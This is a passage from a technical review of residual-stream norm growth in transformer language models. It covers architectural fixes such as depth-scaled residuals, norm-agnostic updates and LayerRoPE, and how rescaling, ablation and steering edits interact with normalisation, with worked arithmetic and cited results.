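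Steadier training is a plausible alternative explanation. Normalising a module's output also divides the gradient by the output's original norm, so an unusually large output no longer causes an unusually large gradient. Pre-norm runs had many sudden jumps in the gradient, while Peri-LN runs had few.

### Beam: dividing the stream by √n

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model released by the company Reflection. It has 501.3 billion parameters, of which it uses 23.4 billion per token, and 52 layers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a "depth-scaled residual connection" that the company added to sandwich norm. If u₁, u₂, … are the vectors that the model has added to the stream, then after n of them the stream is

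x_n = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_n)/√n

The model can compute this one step at a time:

x_n = √((n − 1)/n) x_{n−1} + u_n/√n

If the writes are perpendicular and equally long, the norm of the stream is the same at every depth. The norm would still grow by a factor of about 10 over Beam's 104 sublayers if the writes were aligned.

The exact scaling rule matters. When Sun, Song and colleagues moved their 1/√ℓ factor so that it applied to the stream after each addition, training failed, with a perplexity of 1,358. Dividing the stream by √ℓ in every layer shrinks old content repeatedly, so after 12 layers the embedding would be about 22,000 times smaller. Beam's rule instead divides every write by the same total factor, √n, so old and new writes keep their proportions.

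Dividing the whole stream by √n changes its norm but not its direction, and the sublayers and the output matrix receive only the direction. With the same weights, Beam would therefore have the same predictions and weight gradients without the division, apart from the effects of rounding and the tiny constant in each normalisation step. The rule should affect loss only through numerical precision, which is a good reason to use it in a very large model.

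A large norm therefore cannot harm such a model by its size alone. The effect of each write depends on its length relative to the stream's, and Beam's rule leaves that ratio unchanged.

Beam also starts the gains on its writes at 1/√52, or about 0.14. This does affect the relative lengths, because the embedding does not shrink with the writes. The norms in early layers can then be quite small, but according to the report this did not interfere with learning. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a similar scheme for a large dense model, with smaller initial gains in deeper networks.

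### Zyphra's norm-agnostic network

Figliolia and Millidge, at Zyphra, redesigned the update so that the stream's norm doesn't affect how much a sublayer's output turns the stream. They write the stream as h = ρh̄, where h̄ is the direction scaled to norm √d and ρ = ‖h‖/√d is a single number. The sublayers work only with h̄.

Their first version, the unstable one described earlier, multiplied each write by ρ:

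h′ = ρ(h̄ + f(h̄))

The growth compounds because early writes point largely along the stream. Suppose each write is 0.2h̄. In an ordinary model, eighty such writes, each of length 0.2, raise the norm from 1 to 17. In this version, each write multiplies the norm by 1.2, so eighty of them raise it from 1 to about 2 million. The change was meant to fix weak late layers, but it made the gradients there many orders of magnitude larger than those in early layers, so the early layers hardly learned.

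The final version removes the part of each write that causes this compounding. It does so in four steps:

1. The sublayer computes its write f from h̄ and subtracts the mean of the entries.
2. The model removes the part of f that is parallel to the stream, leaving f⊥ = f − (f · h̄/‖h̄‖²) h̄.
3. It rescales f⊥ to norm √d. Call the result v.
4. It multiplies v by αm. Here α is a learned number for each sublayer, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on h̄, which lets the model turn a sublayer down for tokens where it has little to add.

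The new stream is h′ = ρ(h̄ + αm v). Since v is perpendicular to h̄ and equally long, the write turns the stream by the angle arctan(αm), whatever the value of ρ. The model stores the new direction and the new norm separately:

h̄′ = (h̄ + αm v)/√(1 + α²m²)

log ρ′ = log ρ + ½ log(1 + α²m²)

The activation (1, 9, 3, 3) shows the difference, if we skip the subtraction of the mean. An ordinary model that adds the write (4, 10, −2, 4) gets (5, 19, 1, 7), and the norm rises from 10 to 20.9. The write is the sum of a part parallel to the activation, (1, 9, 3, 3), and a perpendicular part, (3, 1, −5, 1). The norm-agnostic update discards the parallel part and rescales the perpendicular part. With αm = 0.3, the result points in the same direction as the ordinary model's, 17° from the original activation, but the norm rises only to 10.4.

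The model still uses the norm at the end, when it compares h̄ with the embedding of each token in the vocabulary and multiplies the resulting cosines by the final ρ. A larger ρ makes the probabilities more sharply peaked, so the norm acts as a measure of confidence.

Figliolia and Millidge compared the design with ordinary mixture-of-experts models at five depths. Every model had 900 million parameters, so the deeper ones were narrower. Each used 150 million parameters per token and trained on 50 billion tokens. The norm-agnostic models had a lower training loss at every depth, and the gap tended to widen with depth. The table gives accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. HellaSwag accuracy followed the loss more closely than scores on the other benchmarks did.

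| Layers | Ordinary | Norm-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50.8% | 51.7% |
| 22 | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| 28 | 51.4% | 53.3% |
| 34 | 51.6% | 53.0% |
| 40 | 51.5% | 53.4% |

These results are the best support for the claim that the growth is harmful because it makes late writes too weak. The ordinary models gained almost nothing from going beyond 22 layers, while the norm-agnostic ones kept improving, though unevenly. α started at 1/√ℓ, so it was smaller in later layers, but after training the average value of αm was roughly equal across layers. Training could adjust how far each layer turns the stream, and it did not keep the changes small in late layers.

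Ordinary models reached norms up to 120 times larger than those of their norm-agnostic counterparts. That largest difference was in the shallowest model, which had 18 layers, but loss improved most in the deepest models. If large norms directly caused the harm, the biggest reduction in norm should have brought the biggest improvement in loss.

### LayerRoPE: better loss with a larger norm

Srivastava and Kanan reject the idea that growth needs to be corrected. In 16 trained models from nine families, they found that the learned gains of the normalisation steps change systematically with depth, which they interpret as a signal of each layer's position. LayerRoPE makes this signal explicit. All layers share one gain vector. In layer ℓ, the model multiplies this vector by e^a(ℓ + 1)^b, where a and b are learned, and rotates it by an angle that depends on ℓ. It does this for both the input and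 the output of each sublayer.

The trained models scaled down the inputs to late layers and amplified their outputs. At 1.3 billion parameters, LayerRoPE's final variance was 4 times that of the pre-norm model and 14 times that of the model with LayerNorm Scaling, so its norm was about 2 and 3.7 times as large. It still had the lowest loss at every size from 58 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Srivastava and Kanan estimate that it matched the loss of the largest pre-norm model with 3.4 times less computation.

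They also trained narrow models with 48 to 512 layers, where any harm from growth should be greatest. LayerRoPE improved almost steadily up to 512 layers. Standard pre-norm stopped improving after 256, while Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling, the two designs meant to limit this growth, got worse beyond 96.

This is strong evidence against treating growth as a defect, but weak writes in late layers could still be harmful. LayerRoPE amplifies writes, which is what late layers would need if their writes were too small relative to the residual stream.

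### Is growth to blame for the worse loss?

Lower loss in these models does not show that growth was harmful, because every design that lowered the loss also changed how the model learns. Franke and colleagues distinguish two possible benefits of normalisation. Later layers no longer need to produce larger outputs to affect a growing residual stream, and every layer receives inputs of a consistent size, which makes it easier to find one learning rate that suits them all.

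To see why the second benefit matters, suppose the loss curves 100 times more steeply in one direction than in another. The learning rate must be low enough for the steep direction, and even the best rate then removes only about 2% of the remaining error per step. With equal curvature, a single step could remove all of it. Franke and colleagues' model has slower norm growth and trains up to 40% faster than a comparable GPT, but it also bounds the weights and needs no weight decay, so the speed-up could come from any of these differences.

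Pre-norm models still did worst when each design had its own learning rate, so a poorly tuned baseline does not fully explain the gap. Srivastava and Kanan tuned the rate separately for each design at sizes up to 554 million parameters and extrapolated to 1.3 billion. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the largest models had perplexities of 21.0 for pre-norm, 16.7 for LayerNorm Scaling, 15.7 for Peri-LN and 14.0 for LayerRoPE. However, the gradient that passes back through a normalisation step shrinks as the stream grows, so changing how the norm grows with depth also changes how fast early and late layers learn relative to each other. A single learning rate for the whole model cannot correct these differences between layers.

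The evidence therefore suggests that any harm likely comes from the size of the writes relative to the stream, and from the gradients that depend on it. A direct test would be to lengthen the late writes of a pre-norm model while adjusting each layer's learning rate so that its weights changed as fast as before. If the loss still fell, weak late writes would be the cause.

Leaving the residual stream as it is may also do only modest harm in large models. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) replaces the plain sum of earlier layer outputs with a learned weighting, so that each layer can draw more on some outputs than on others. In a model with 48 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this made the size of layer outputs and gradients more uniform across depth and improved results on every task the team evaluated. Moonshot, the company behind the method, then used it in Kimi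 K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the improvement there was consistent but small, and that the method added about 4% to the training cost.

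## What do later layers do when a token's norm is changed?

In a pre-norm model, multiplying a token's activation by a positive number does not change the next sublayer's output, but it does change how large that output is relative to the activation. Doubling the norm halves the relative size of every later sublayer's output for that token. For the same reason, the norms of ordinary tokens should become more alike with depth, although no published experiment seems to have tested this directly.

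### Why a larger norm weakens later writes

Suppose a researcher multiplies an activation h by a positive number c. The next sublayer normalises its input, so the factor cancels and the sublayer writes the same vector u as before. The stream becomes

ch + u = c(h + u/c)

The next normalisation removes the outer c from c(h + u/c), leaving the direction of h + u/c. The result is the same as leaving h alone and dividing u by c.

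This argument applies at every later sublayer, so multiplying a token's activation by c has the same effect on the model's output as dividing every later write to that token by c, apart from the tiny constant in the normalisation step. From the second sublayer after the change onward, the writes usually change too, because those sublayers read an activation that points in a different direction.

If a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 30 to an activation of norm 100, the activation turns by about 17 degrees. The tangent of this angle is the length of the added vector divided by the activation's norm, here 0.3.

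| Edit before the write | Norm | Length of the write | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to a third | 33.3 | 30 | 42° |
| None | 100 | 30 | 16.7° |
| Tripled | 300 | 30 | 5.7° |

If c is extremely large, the later layers' writes hardly affect the final stream, and the model predicts what the logit lens would show at the edited layer. If c is close to zero, the final stream consists almost entirely of those writes.

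Rescaling can also stop a later block from fully removing what an earlier block added. Suppose an early block adds 1,000 to one entry of the first token's activation and a late block subtracts 1,000. If a researcher scales the activation up by 10% in between, the entry rises to 1,100, but the late block still subtracts only 1,000. The remaining 100 could be much larger than every other entry in the activation.

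Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, derived the same rule for a simplified transformer that has attention but no feed-forward networks. They treated depth as continuous, so that each token's direction θ moves smoothly over the surface of a sphere. In the pre-norm version, its speed is

speed of θ = (length of the part of the write perpendicular to θ) / r

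where r is the token's norm. The sandwich-norm version has the same 1/r, but scales the write to length 1 first. In the post-norm version r is always 1, so it has no effect. In the simplest pre-norm case, all tokens start with the same norm and perpendicular directions, and doubling the starting norm halves the speed at which their directions begin to approach one another.

### Does RMSNorm make every edit norm-preserving?

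In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen propose steering by rotating activations, which leaves their norms unchanged. One of their reasons is that RMSNorm puts every activation on a sphere of fixed size, "making any prior modification effectively norm-preserving". This is correct for the normalized copy that the next sublayer reads, but the residual stream keeps whatever norm the modification gave it.

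Suppose a researcher adds a perpendicular steering vector of length 100 to an activation of norm 100. The norm rises to 141, and the concept score becomes 0.71. A norm-preserving edit could produce the same direction with a norm of 100, and the next sublayer would write the same vector in both cases.

The two versions diverge once later layers add to the activation. If those layers add a total of 200 in a direction perpendicular to everything so far, the final concept score is 0.41 after plain addition but 0.32 after the norm-preserving edit. Plain addition leaves the activation with a larger norm, so later layers dilute the edit less, but they also dilute the rest of the activation less, by the same proportion.

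Normalisation completely removes a change in norm made after the last layer's write, because only the final normalisation follows. Researchers usually steer at earlier layers. If norms grow by 17% per layer, an activation with eight layers to go has only about 28% of its final norm, so later layers will still add a lot to it. Aparin and Gaintseva found that changing only the norm of a strongly steered activation had a large effect on perplexity, which would not happen if normalisation removed the difference.

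### Removing one write changes the effect of the others

Deleting part of the stream also changes its norm. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models (2024)* reports that replacing the output of a last-layer attention head with zeros can reduce the stream's norm by around 5%. The final normalisation then scales up the contributions of all the other components by about the same percentage.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured how much changes in LayerNorm's scaling factor matter in GPT-2 small. They removed each attention head's output from the final residual stream and recorded the change in the score of the correct next token. They then compared this with a common estimate that keeps the scaling factor from the unedited run. Ignoring the change in scale gave the estimate an average error of 49% of the average effect.

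*Conditional Co-Ablation (2026)* used a fixed scaling factor to separate the effect of rescaling from other reactions to an edit. The study searched GPT-2 small for backup heads, which become more active when other heads stop working. Because rescaling might make ordinary heads look like backups, the study reused the scaling factors from an intact run. Its score for telling backup heads from others rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect, so rescaling had made the backups slightly harder to find.

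Some models also appear to control their confidence by changing the norm of the residual stream. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models (2024)* describes "entropy neurons" in the last feed-forward network, which have large output weights but little direct effect on the relative scores of tokens, because they write mostly in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation shrinks the other components and brings the token scores closer together.

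If a layer adds a vector of length 75 perpendicular to an activation of norm 100, the norm rises to 125. If the output matrix maps the added vector to zero, the final normalization shrinks every token's score to 80% of its previous size. When there are only two candidate tokens and their scores differ by 5, the difference falls to 4, and the probability of the higher-scoring token falls from 99.3% to 98.2%. This mechanism could contribute to the correlation that Zhang and colleagues found between larger late-layer norms and greater uncertainty about the next token.

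### Why the norms of ordinary tokens should become more alike

The same arithmetic applies to differences in norm that arise naturally. Suppose two tokens have norms of 80 and 120, and each receives a perpendicular write of length 60. Their norms become √(80² + 60²) = 100 and √(120² + 60²) ≈ 134, so the ratio between them falls from 1.5 to 1.34. Further writes of the same length continue the trend:

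| Number of writes | First token's norm | Second token's norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 120 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 100 | 134 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 156 | 180 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 206 | 224 | 1.09 |

Each write adds 3,600 to both squared norms, so the difference between them stays at 8,000 but becomes a smaller share of the total. Writes that point along the stream have a similar effect, because they add the same length to both tokens. This is consistent with the equations from Karagodin and colleagues for the pre-norm case, in which a token's norm grows at a rate that depends on the tokens' directions but not on its own current norm.

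The convergence also follows from Figliolia and Millidge's point that a layer can match the size of its write only to the average norm. The write is then too small relative to a token with an unusually large norm and too large relative to one with an unusually small norm, and in both cases the token's norm moves closer to the average.

The convergence should be fast. If each layer multiplies the typical norm by g, the relative difference between two tokens' squared norms shrinks by a factor of g² per layer. The difference halves about every eight layers at GPT-2 XL's growth rate of 4.5% per layer, and about every two layers at the 17% implied for Llama-3.1-8B. Differences between the embeddings' norms should therefore disappear long before the last layer, and any remaining spread must come mainly from the layers' writes.

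If writes are perpendicular to the stream and their lengths vary independently from layer to layer, the spread settles at approximately

CV of norms ≈ CV of write lengths × √((g² − 1)/(g² + 1))

At 17% growth, write lengths with a CV of 20% would produce norms with a CV of about 8%, which is typical of the Llama and Qwen models. At 4.5% growth, it would be about 4%. The norms vary less than the writes because long and short writes partly cancel out over many layers. If the same tokens received long writes in every layer, nothing would cancel and the norms would also have a CV of 20%.

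### What the convergence argument leaves open

The argument does not explain the wide spread in Gemma-2-9B-it. If its norms grow by 7% per layer, as in Gemma-2-2B, independent writes would need a CV of nearly 200% to keep the norms at a CV of about 50%. That much variation seems unlikely, although the formula is only rough for such large spreads. A better explanation might be that some tokens receive longer writes, or writes more closely aligned with the stream, in layer after layer. No one appears to have measured whether this happens.

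The argument also assumes, as Figliolia and Millidge say, that a sublayer gets no information about a token's norm. But the direction of an activation can carry some. Suppose one entry is 100 in every token. With gains of 1, RMSNorm changes it to 100√d/‖h‖, so the entry is smaller in tokens with larger norms. Most tokens do share a few large entries, and a sublayer could learn to write longer vectors when those entries are small after RMSNorm. That would slow the convergence. These entries would not reveal a researcher's rescaling, because it multiplies them by the same factor as all the others.

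The measurements are broadly consistent with convergence but do not prove it. The spread of norms narrows after the first few layers in the Llama, Mistral and Falcon models that Dalili and colleagues measured, but widens in GPT-OSS-20B. A narrowing spread could also have another cause, such as later layers writing vectors of more similar length.

A researcher could test this directly by multiplying one token's activation by 1.5 in an early layer, running the rest of the model, and comparing the token's norm at each later layer with its norm in an unedited run. The ratio should fall from 1.5 toward 1, and it should fall faster in models whose norms grow faster.

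### Can a model work without rescaling each token?

Baroni and colleagues tested how much GPT-2 needs to divide each activation by its own size. They replaced each token's standard deviation with one fixed number for all tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they changed one normalisation step at a time and trained the model briefly after each change.

The final models worked almost as well as before. On web text, the loss of GPT-2 XL was 2.505, compared with 2.480 for a copy that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation. But on The Pile, another collection of texts, a very small number of passages produced such extreme errors that the average loss rose to 130.

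Sublayers in the altered models receive an activation's norm as well as its direction, and the norms of different tokens became more alike. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm had reached about 3,600 before the change and stayed between roughly 300 and 500 afterwards, close to the norms of other tokens. Baroni and colleagues had added a training penalty for unequal norms, but they saw the same change in experiments without it. This suggests that very large first-token norms depend on normalisation, which keeps them from overwhelming the next sublayer.

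The altered GPT-2 Medium was also more confident than the original, and more often confidently wrong. Switching off the three main entropy neurons increased the original model's loss but had no effect on the altered model. This would be expected if these neurons work by changing the scaling factor in the final normalisation.

The experiment shows that GPT-2 can learn to work without dividing by each token's own norm. The extra training changed the norms, so the result doesn't show how similar they were before.

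### What information does the norm contain?

Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in four datasets. They trained one set of probes on raw activations, another on activations scaled to length 1, and a third on only the norms. The table shows accuracies averaged over the four datasets. Guessing would give about 50%.

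| Model | Raw activation | Direction only | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 81.2% | 81.3% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 77.3% | 77.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 82.4% | 82.2% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86.7% | 86.5% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 86.5% | 86.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 88.3% | 88.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 67.6% | 67.2% | 49.6% |

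Removing the norm never changed probe accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points for any model and dataset. This is a weak test in the Llama and Qwen models, because norms within a layer differ so little that dividing by them barely changes the data. Gemma provides stronger evidence, because its norms vary widely and removing that variation still hardly affected accuracy.

Probing for syntax gives a similar result. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance (2026)* trained probes to recover which words in a sentence depend on each other. At the best layer, the probes recovered 77.6% of these links from raw activations and 77.4% from layer-normalised ones. The gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where norms grow sharply.

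The norm can still contain other information. Zhang and colleagues offer a simple way to think about this. If an activation is a sum of perpendicular features with strengths z₁, z₂, …, then

‖h‖² = z₁² + z₂² + …

The norm therefore measures the total strength of the features but does not indicate which are present. Activations from two texts with opposite sentiments can have the same norm. A token at a difficult point in an argument may have a larger norm because more features are active. Zhang and colleagues also found that suppressing high-norm tokens in late layers damaged performance more than suppressing random tokens. But this does not show that the norm itself mattered, because suppressing a token also removes the information in its direction.

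### Do rare or informative words have larger norms?

Older word embeddings give each word one fixed vector. In *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022) found that the squared norm of this vector reflects how much the word reveals about its neighbours. A technical term reveals more than "the" because it usually appears with a narrow range of words, while "the" can appear almost anywhere. The relationship remained after they removed the effect of word frequency.

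Their theory also covers neural networks that end in a softmax, where a longer final vector tends to make the prediction more specific. This does not carry over directly to the residual stream, because the final normalisation removes the norm before the model calculates its scores. In the Qwen3 and Llama models, larger late-layer norms correlate with less certain predictions.

In GPT-2, rarer tokens tend to have embeddings with larger variance, according to Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. The rank correlation between frequency and variance is −0.63. This affects the first layer because GPT-2 adds a position vector p to each token embedding e before normalising the sum:

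(e + p)/σ(e + p)

Two tokens at the same position receive the same position vector p, but p makes up a smaller share of the sum for the token whose embedding has the larger norm. The position vector thus acts like a fixed-length update to the residual stream, which has less effect when the stream's norm is already large.

The effect of token frequency on embedding norms varies between models. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space (2026)* examined OLMo-1B early in training. When the model used separate input and output matrices, the input embeddings all had norms of about 0.8–1.0, regardless of frequency. When it used one matrix for both, norms rose with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then fell. By the convergence argument, these differences in embedding norm should matter little in later layers unless frequency also affects what the layers add to the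 residual stream.

### Is it worse to rotate an activation or to rescale it?

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared rotating activations with changing their norms. They moved every activation in layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M by the same distance δ, either by rotating it in a random direction or by lengthening or shortening it. Typical norms in these layers were 15–25. For an activation of norm 20, δ = 5 means a rotation of about 14° or a change in norm to 15 or 25.

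They measured the loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. Without edits it was 4.11.

| Size of edit | Increase in loss from rescaling | Increase in loss from rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 |

With edits of size 1, rotation raised the loss 42.9 times as much as rescaling. The ratio fell to 5.4 at size 5 and 1.4 at size 20, partly because the loss from rotation levelled off near 7.7. The figures for the largest edits are less reliable because shortening an activation of norm 15 by 20 would reverse its direction as well as change its norm.

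The arithmetic at the start of this section predicts a large gap between rotation and rescaling for small edits. A rotation changes the stream's direction immediately, while rescaling changes it only after the next write, and by less. If that write is perpendicular to the stream and r times as long, rescaling changes the direction only r/(1 + r²) times as much as a rotation of the same size. This is about 28% for r = 0.3 and 15% for r = 0.15. If the loss grows with the square of the change in direction, rotation should do roughly 13 or 46 times as much damage, respectively. This estimate is rough because Vardhan and Teja edited eight layers and the loss from rotation did not grow exactly with the square.

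The model amplified the rotations much more than the changes in norm. Eight independent edits of size 5 would move an activation by about 14 if the model neither amplified nor dampened them. By layer 15, rescaled activations were 12.7 away from their original positions, while rotated ones were 35.9 away.

### Why did rescaling do more damage to grammar?

The result was the opposite on a test of subject–verb agreement, where rescaling lowered accuracy more than rotation did. The model had to give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of 200 pairs, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". Its accuracy without edits was 89.5%. At size 5, rescaling lowered it by 20.4 percentage points and rotation by 1.6. At size 10, rescaling lowered it by 33.5 points and rotation by 12.4.

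Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and norm have partly different functions, and suggest that the norm represents a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. The evidence for the second claim is weak. The correlation between norm and depth was 0.14, so depth accounts for only about 2% of the variation in norm. Random rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.04, but changing norms at random would weaken any correlation with the norm, whether or not the model used the norm.

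Vardhan and Teja chose at random whether to lengthen or shorten activations, which may have contributed to the result. If this choice differed between the two sentences in a pair, it could change one sentence's probability more than the other's for reasons unrelated to grammar. Using the same scale factor for both sentences, and reporting results for longer and shorter activations separately, would show whether this happened.

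They also tried to repair the damage from edits of size 5 by replacing some of the model's internal values with values from an unedited run.

| Values replaced | Loss recovered after rotation | Loss recovered after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 1.025 (28.4% of the damage) | 0.104 (15.2%) |
| LayerNorm outputs | 0.493 (13.7%) | 0.204 (29.9%) |

Vardhan and Teja infer from the percentages that rotation does its damage mainly through attention, while rescaling acts more through LayerNorm. But both repairs recovered more loss in absolute terms after rotation than after rescaling, because rotation had done much more damage.

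LayerNorm also removes any pure change in norm. Its outputs differ after rescaling only because the vectors added by earlier sublayers make up a different share of the stream, which changes its direction. Replacing those outputs with the normal ones makes the sublayers write their normal vectors, but the model still adds these vectors to a stream with the wrong norm. This may explain why 70% of the damage remained.

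### Do RMSNorm models behave differently?

Other models gave mixed results. In Pythia-1.4B, rotation at size 2 raised the loss 56.8 times as much as rescaling, compared with 23.2 times in the smaller Pythia. In OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, the ratio was 32.7, but repairing attention recovered a larger share of the damage from rescaling than from rotation. The main result reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, where rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation.

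Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalisation may explain the reversal. But RMSNorm and LayerNorm both remove the scale of their input, so that property cannot explain it. A difference in typical norms could explain it, since *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* found much larger norms in Pythia than in a Llama model. If TinyLlama's activations had a norm of about 2, a rescaling edit of size 2 would either double them or reduce them to zero, while a rotation of the same size would turn them by 60°.

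The same problem affects the comparison between the two Pythia models. The ratio falls as edits become larger relative to the activation, so a model with larger norms would have a higher ratio at the same δ even if both models used direction in the same way. Setting each edit to a fixed percentage of the activation's norm would make the models comparable and show whether RMSNorm makes a difference.

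## How large is an intervention compared with the activation it changes?

The same steering vector can rotate one activation by 46° and another by 2°, because the effect depends on the vector's length relative to the activation's norm. Several papers from 2026 therefore set or report steering strength as a fraction of that norm. Other interventions change norms as a side effect. For instance, thousands of edits to GPT-2 XL's weights nearly halved the activation norms in its late layers.

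### How much does an added vector change the norm?

Additive steering replaces an activation h with h′ = h + αv, where v has length 1. The new norm follows from the same formula as after a layer's write:

‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² + 2α(h · v) + α²

With r = α/‖h‖ as the relative strength and c as the cosine of the angle between h and v, this becomes

‖h′‖/‖h‖ = √(1 + 2rc + r²)

The first table assumes that v is perpendicular to the activation, so c is 0.

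| Relative strength | Increase in norm | Turn | Concept score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5.7° | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 26.6° | 0.45 |
| 1 | 41.4% | 45.0° | 0.71 |
| 2 | 123.6% | 63.4° | 0.89 |

A weak edit changes little besides the activation's direction. Raising its relative strength from 0.1 to 1 makes the angle of rotation about 8 times as large, but the increase in norm about 83 times as large.

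When v is not perpendicular to the activation, adding and subtracting it change the activation's norm by different amounts. With c = 0.3 and r = 1, adding v raises the norm by 61%, while subtracting it raises the norm by 18%. This asymmetry could be common, because the activations in a layer share a large component. If v points partly along that component, c will have the same sign for nearly every token. Steering can also reduce the norm, by about 5% when c = −0.3 and r = 0.3.

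### The same vector in different layers and models

Shin's median norms show how much the effect of a fixed α can vary. The table assumes a perpendicular vector of length 20.

| Model and layer | Median norm | Relative strength | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, layer 24 | 19.0 | 1.05 | 46° |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 24 | 28.1 | 0.71 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 7 | 40.8 | 0.49 | 26° |
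| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, deepest layer measured | about 74 | 0.27 | 15° |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, layer 28 | 547.3 | 0.04 | 2° |

A researcher who tries the same values of α in every layer therefore tests strong edits in early layers and weak ones in late layers. This may have affected the results of *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), which tested whether models can detect that someone has steered them. For four of its five models, the paper used vectors of length 1 and values of α between 1 and 8. The search ran from layer 2 to near the end of three of these models, and to about halfway through the fourth, Qwen3-32B. The best setting was always in layers 2 to 8. Larger values of α might have worked in later layers.

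Singh and colleagues' fifth model, Gemma 3 27B, is evidence against this explanation. They did not scale its steering vectors to length 1, because its activations have very high norms. Each vector was the difference between one concept's activation and the average over all concepts. Such differences usually get longer as norms grow, so the strength should have increased roughly in proportion to the norm, yet the best layers were still 2 and 8. Early layers may really be better for this task, but one model is not enough to show that this is true of the others.

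The change in norm could also reveal the steering. Singh and colleagues point out that a model could reliably report tampering by applying a simple threshold to the norm, without any deeper self-knowledge. A perpendicular vector with a relative strength of 1 raises the norm by 41%, which is about five standard deviations in a layer where norms have a CV of 8%. At a relative strength of 0.1, the increase would be far too small to notice.

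### Setting the strength as a fraction of the norm

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* avoids a fixed α by using

h′ = h + r‖h‖v

The paper tries values of r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, in one Llama, one Qwen and one Gemma model. It uses this rule because a single α would be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. It applies the rule to four methods that differ only in how they choose v, so differences between their results come from the direction, not the available strengths. The rule does not extend to methods that rotate an activation or move it part of the way toward a target, so those need their own scales.

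*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used the same rule with r = 1 to shorten Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning. The added vector was as long as the activation, so it would turn the activation by 45° if the two were perpendicular. The method added it only at paragraph breaks after the first 255 tokens. On GSM8K, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. A model can apparently tolerate very large edits if they affect few tokens. But on competition problems, the same strength made the model switch to Chinese in 37% of attempts.

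Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, chose strengths differently but reported the size of each edit as

ρ = ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖

For additive steering, ρ equals the relative strength. The study steered models from one language to another and compared two methods of finding the steering direction, with ρ held equal. In Qwen 3.5-2B, one method switched the output from English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases and the other in 11.2%. Comparing them at equal α would have been unfair because the two methods produce vectors of very different lengths.

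Srivastav also added random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. At one setting in the same model, 99.4% of the output characters were Chinese with steering and 2.7% with a random vector. The size of the edit therefore cannot explain the switch. The two vectors can still change the activation's norm by different amounts. A random vector is almost perpendicular to any activation, so at ρ = 1 it raises the norm by about 41%, while a steering vector with c = 0.3 would raise it by 61%.

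For other kinds of edit, the same ρ can describe different changes. A ρ of 0.1 could mean that the activation turned by 5.7° or that it became 10% shorter without turning. Vardhan and Teja found that rotating and rescaling activations by the same distance had very different effects, so a study should report the change in norm and the turn separately.

### Each token's norm or the layer's average?

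A researcher can scale an intervention by the layer's average norm instead of each token's own norm. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) added αmv to every token, where m is the average norm at that layer. The relative strength for a token with activation h is then αm/‖h‖, so it varies more between tokens when their norms are more spread out. The table shows the relative strength for tokens one standard deviation above and below the mean norm when the intended value is 0.5.

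| CV of norms in the layer | Token above the mean | Token below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (typical of Llama and Qwen, last prompt token) | 0.46, a turn of 25° | 0.54, a turn of 29° |
| 16% (upper end for generated tokens in their chat models) | 0.43, a turn of 23° | 0.60, a turn of 31° |
| 52.7% (Gemma-2-9B-it, last prompt token) | 0.33, a turn of 18° | 1.06, a turn of 47° |

The two methods are nearly equivalent for ordinary tokens in the Llama and Qwen chat models, but they differ greatly for prompt tokens in Gemma-2-9B-it and for first tokens in most models.

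The average is also easy to get wrong. Heidari and colleagues report that they included padding tokens in theirs, although they had computed the steering direction from the last real token of each prompt. In GPT-2 XL, padding tokens have much larger norms than other tokens. If the same is true of the Qwen and Olmo models they studied, m was too large and ordinary tokens received a stronger edit than the stated α suggests. The error would also depend on how much prompt lengths varied within a batch, since shorter prompts need more padding.

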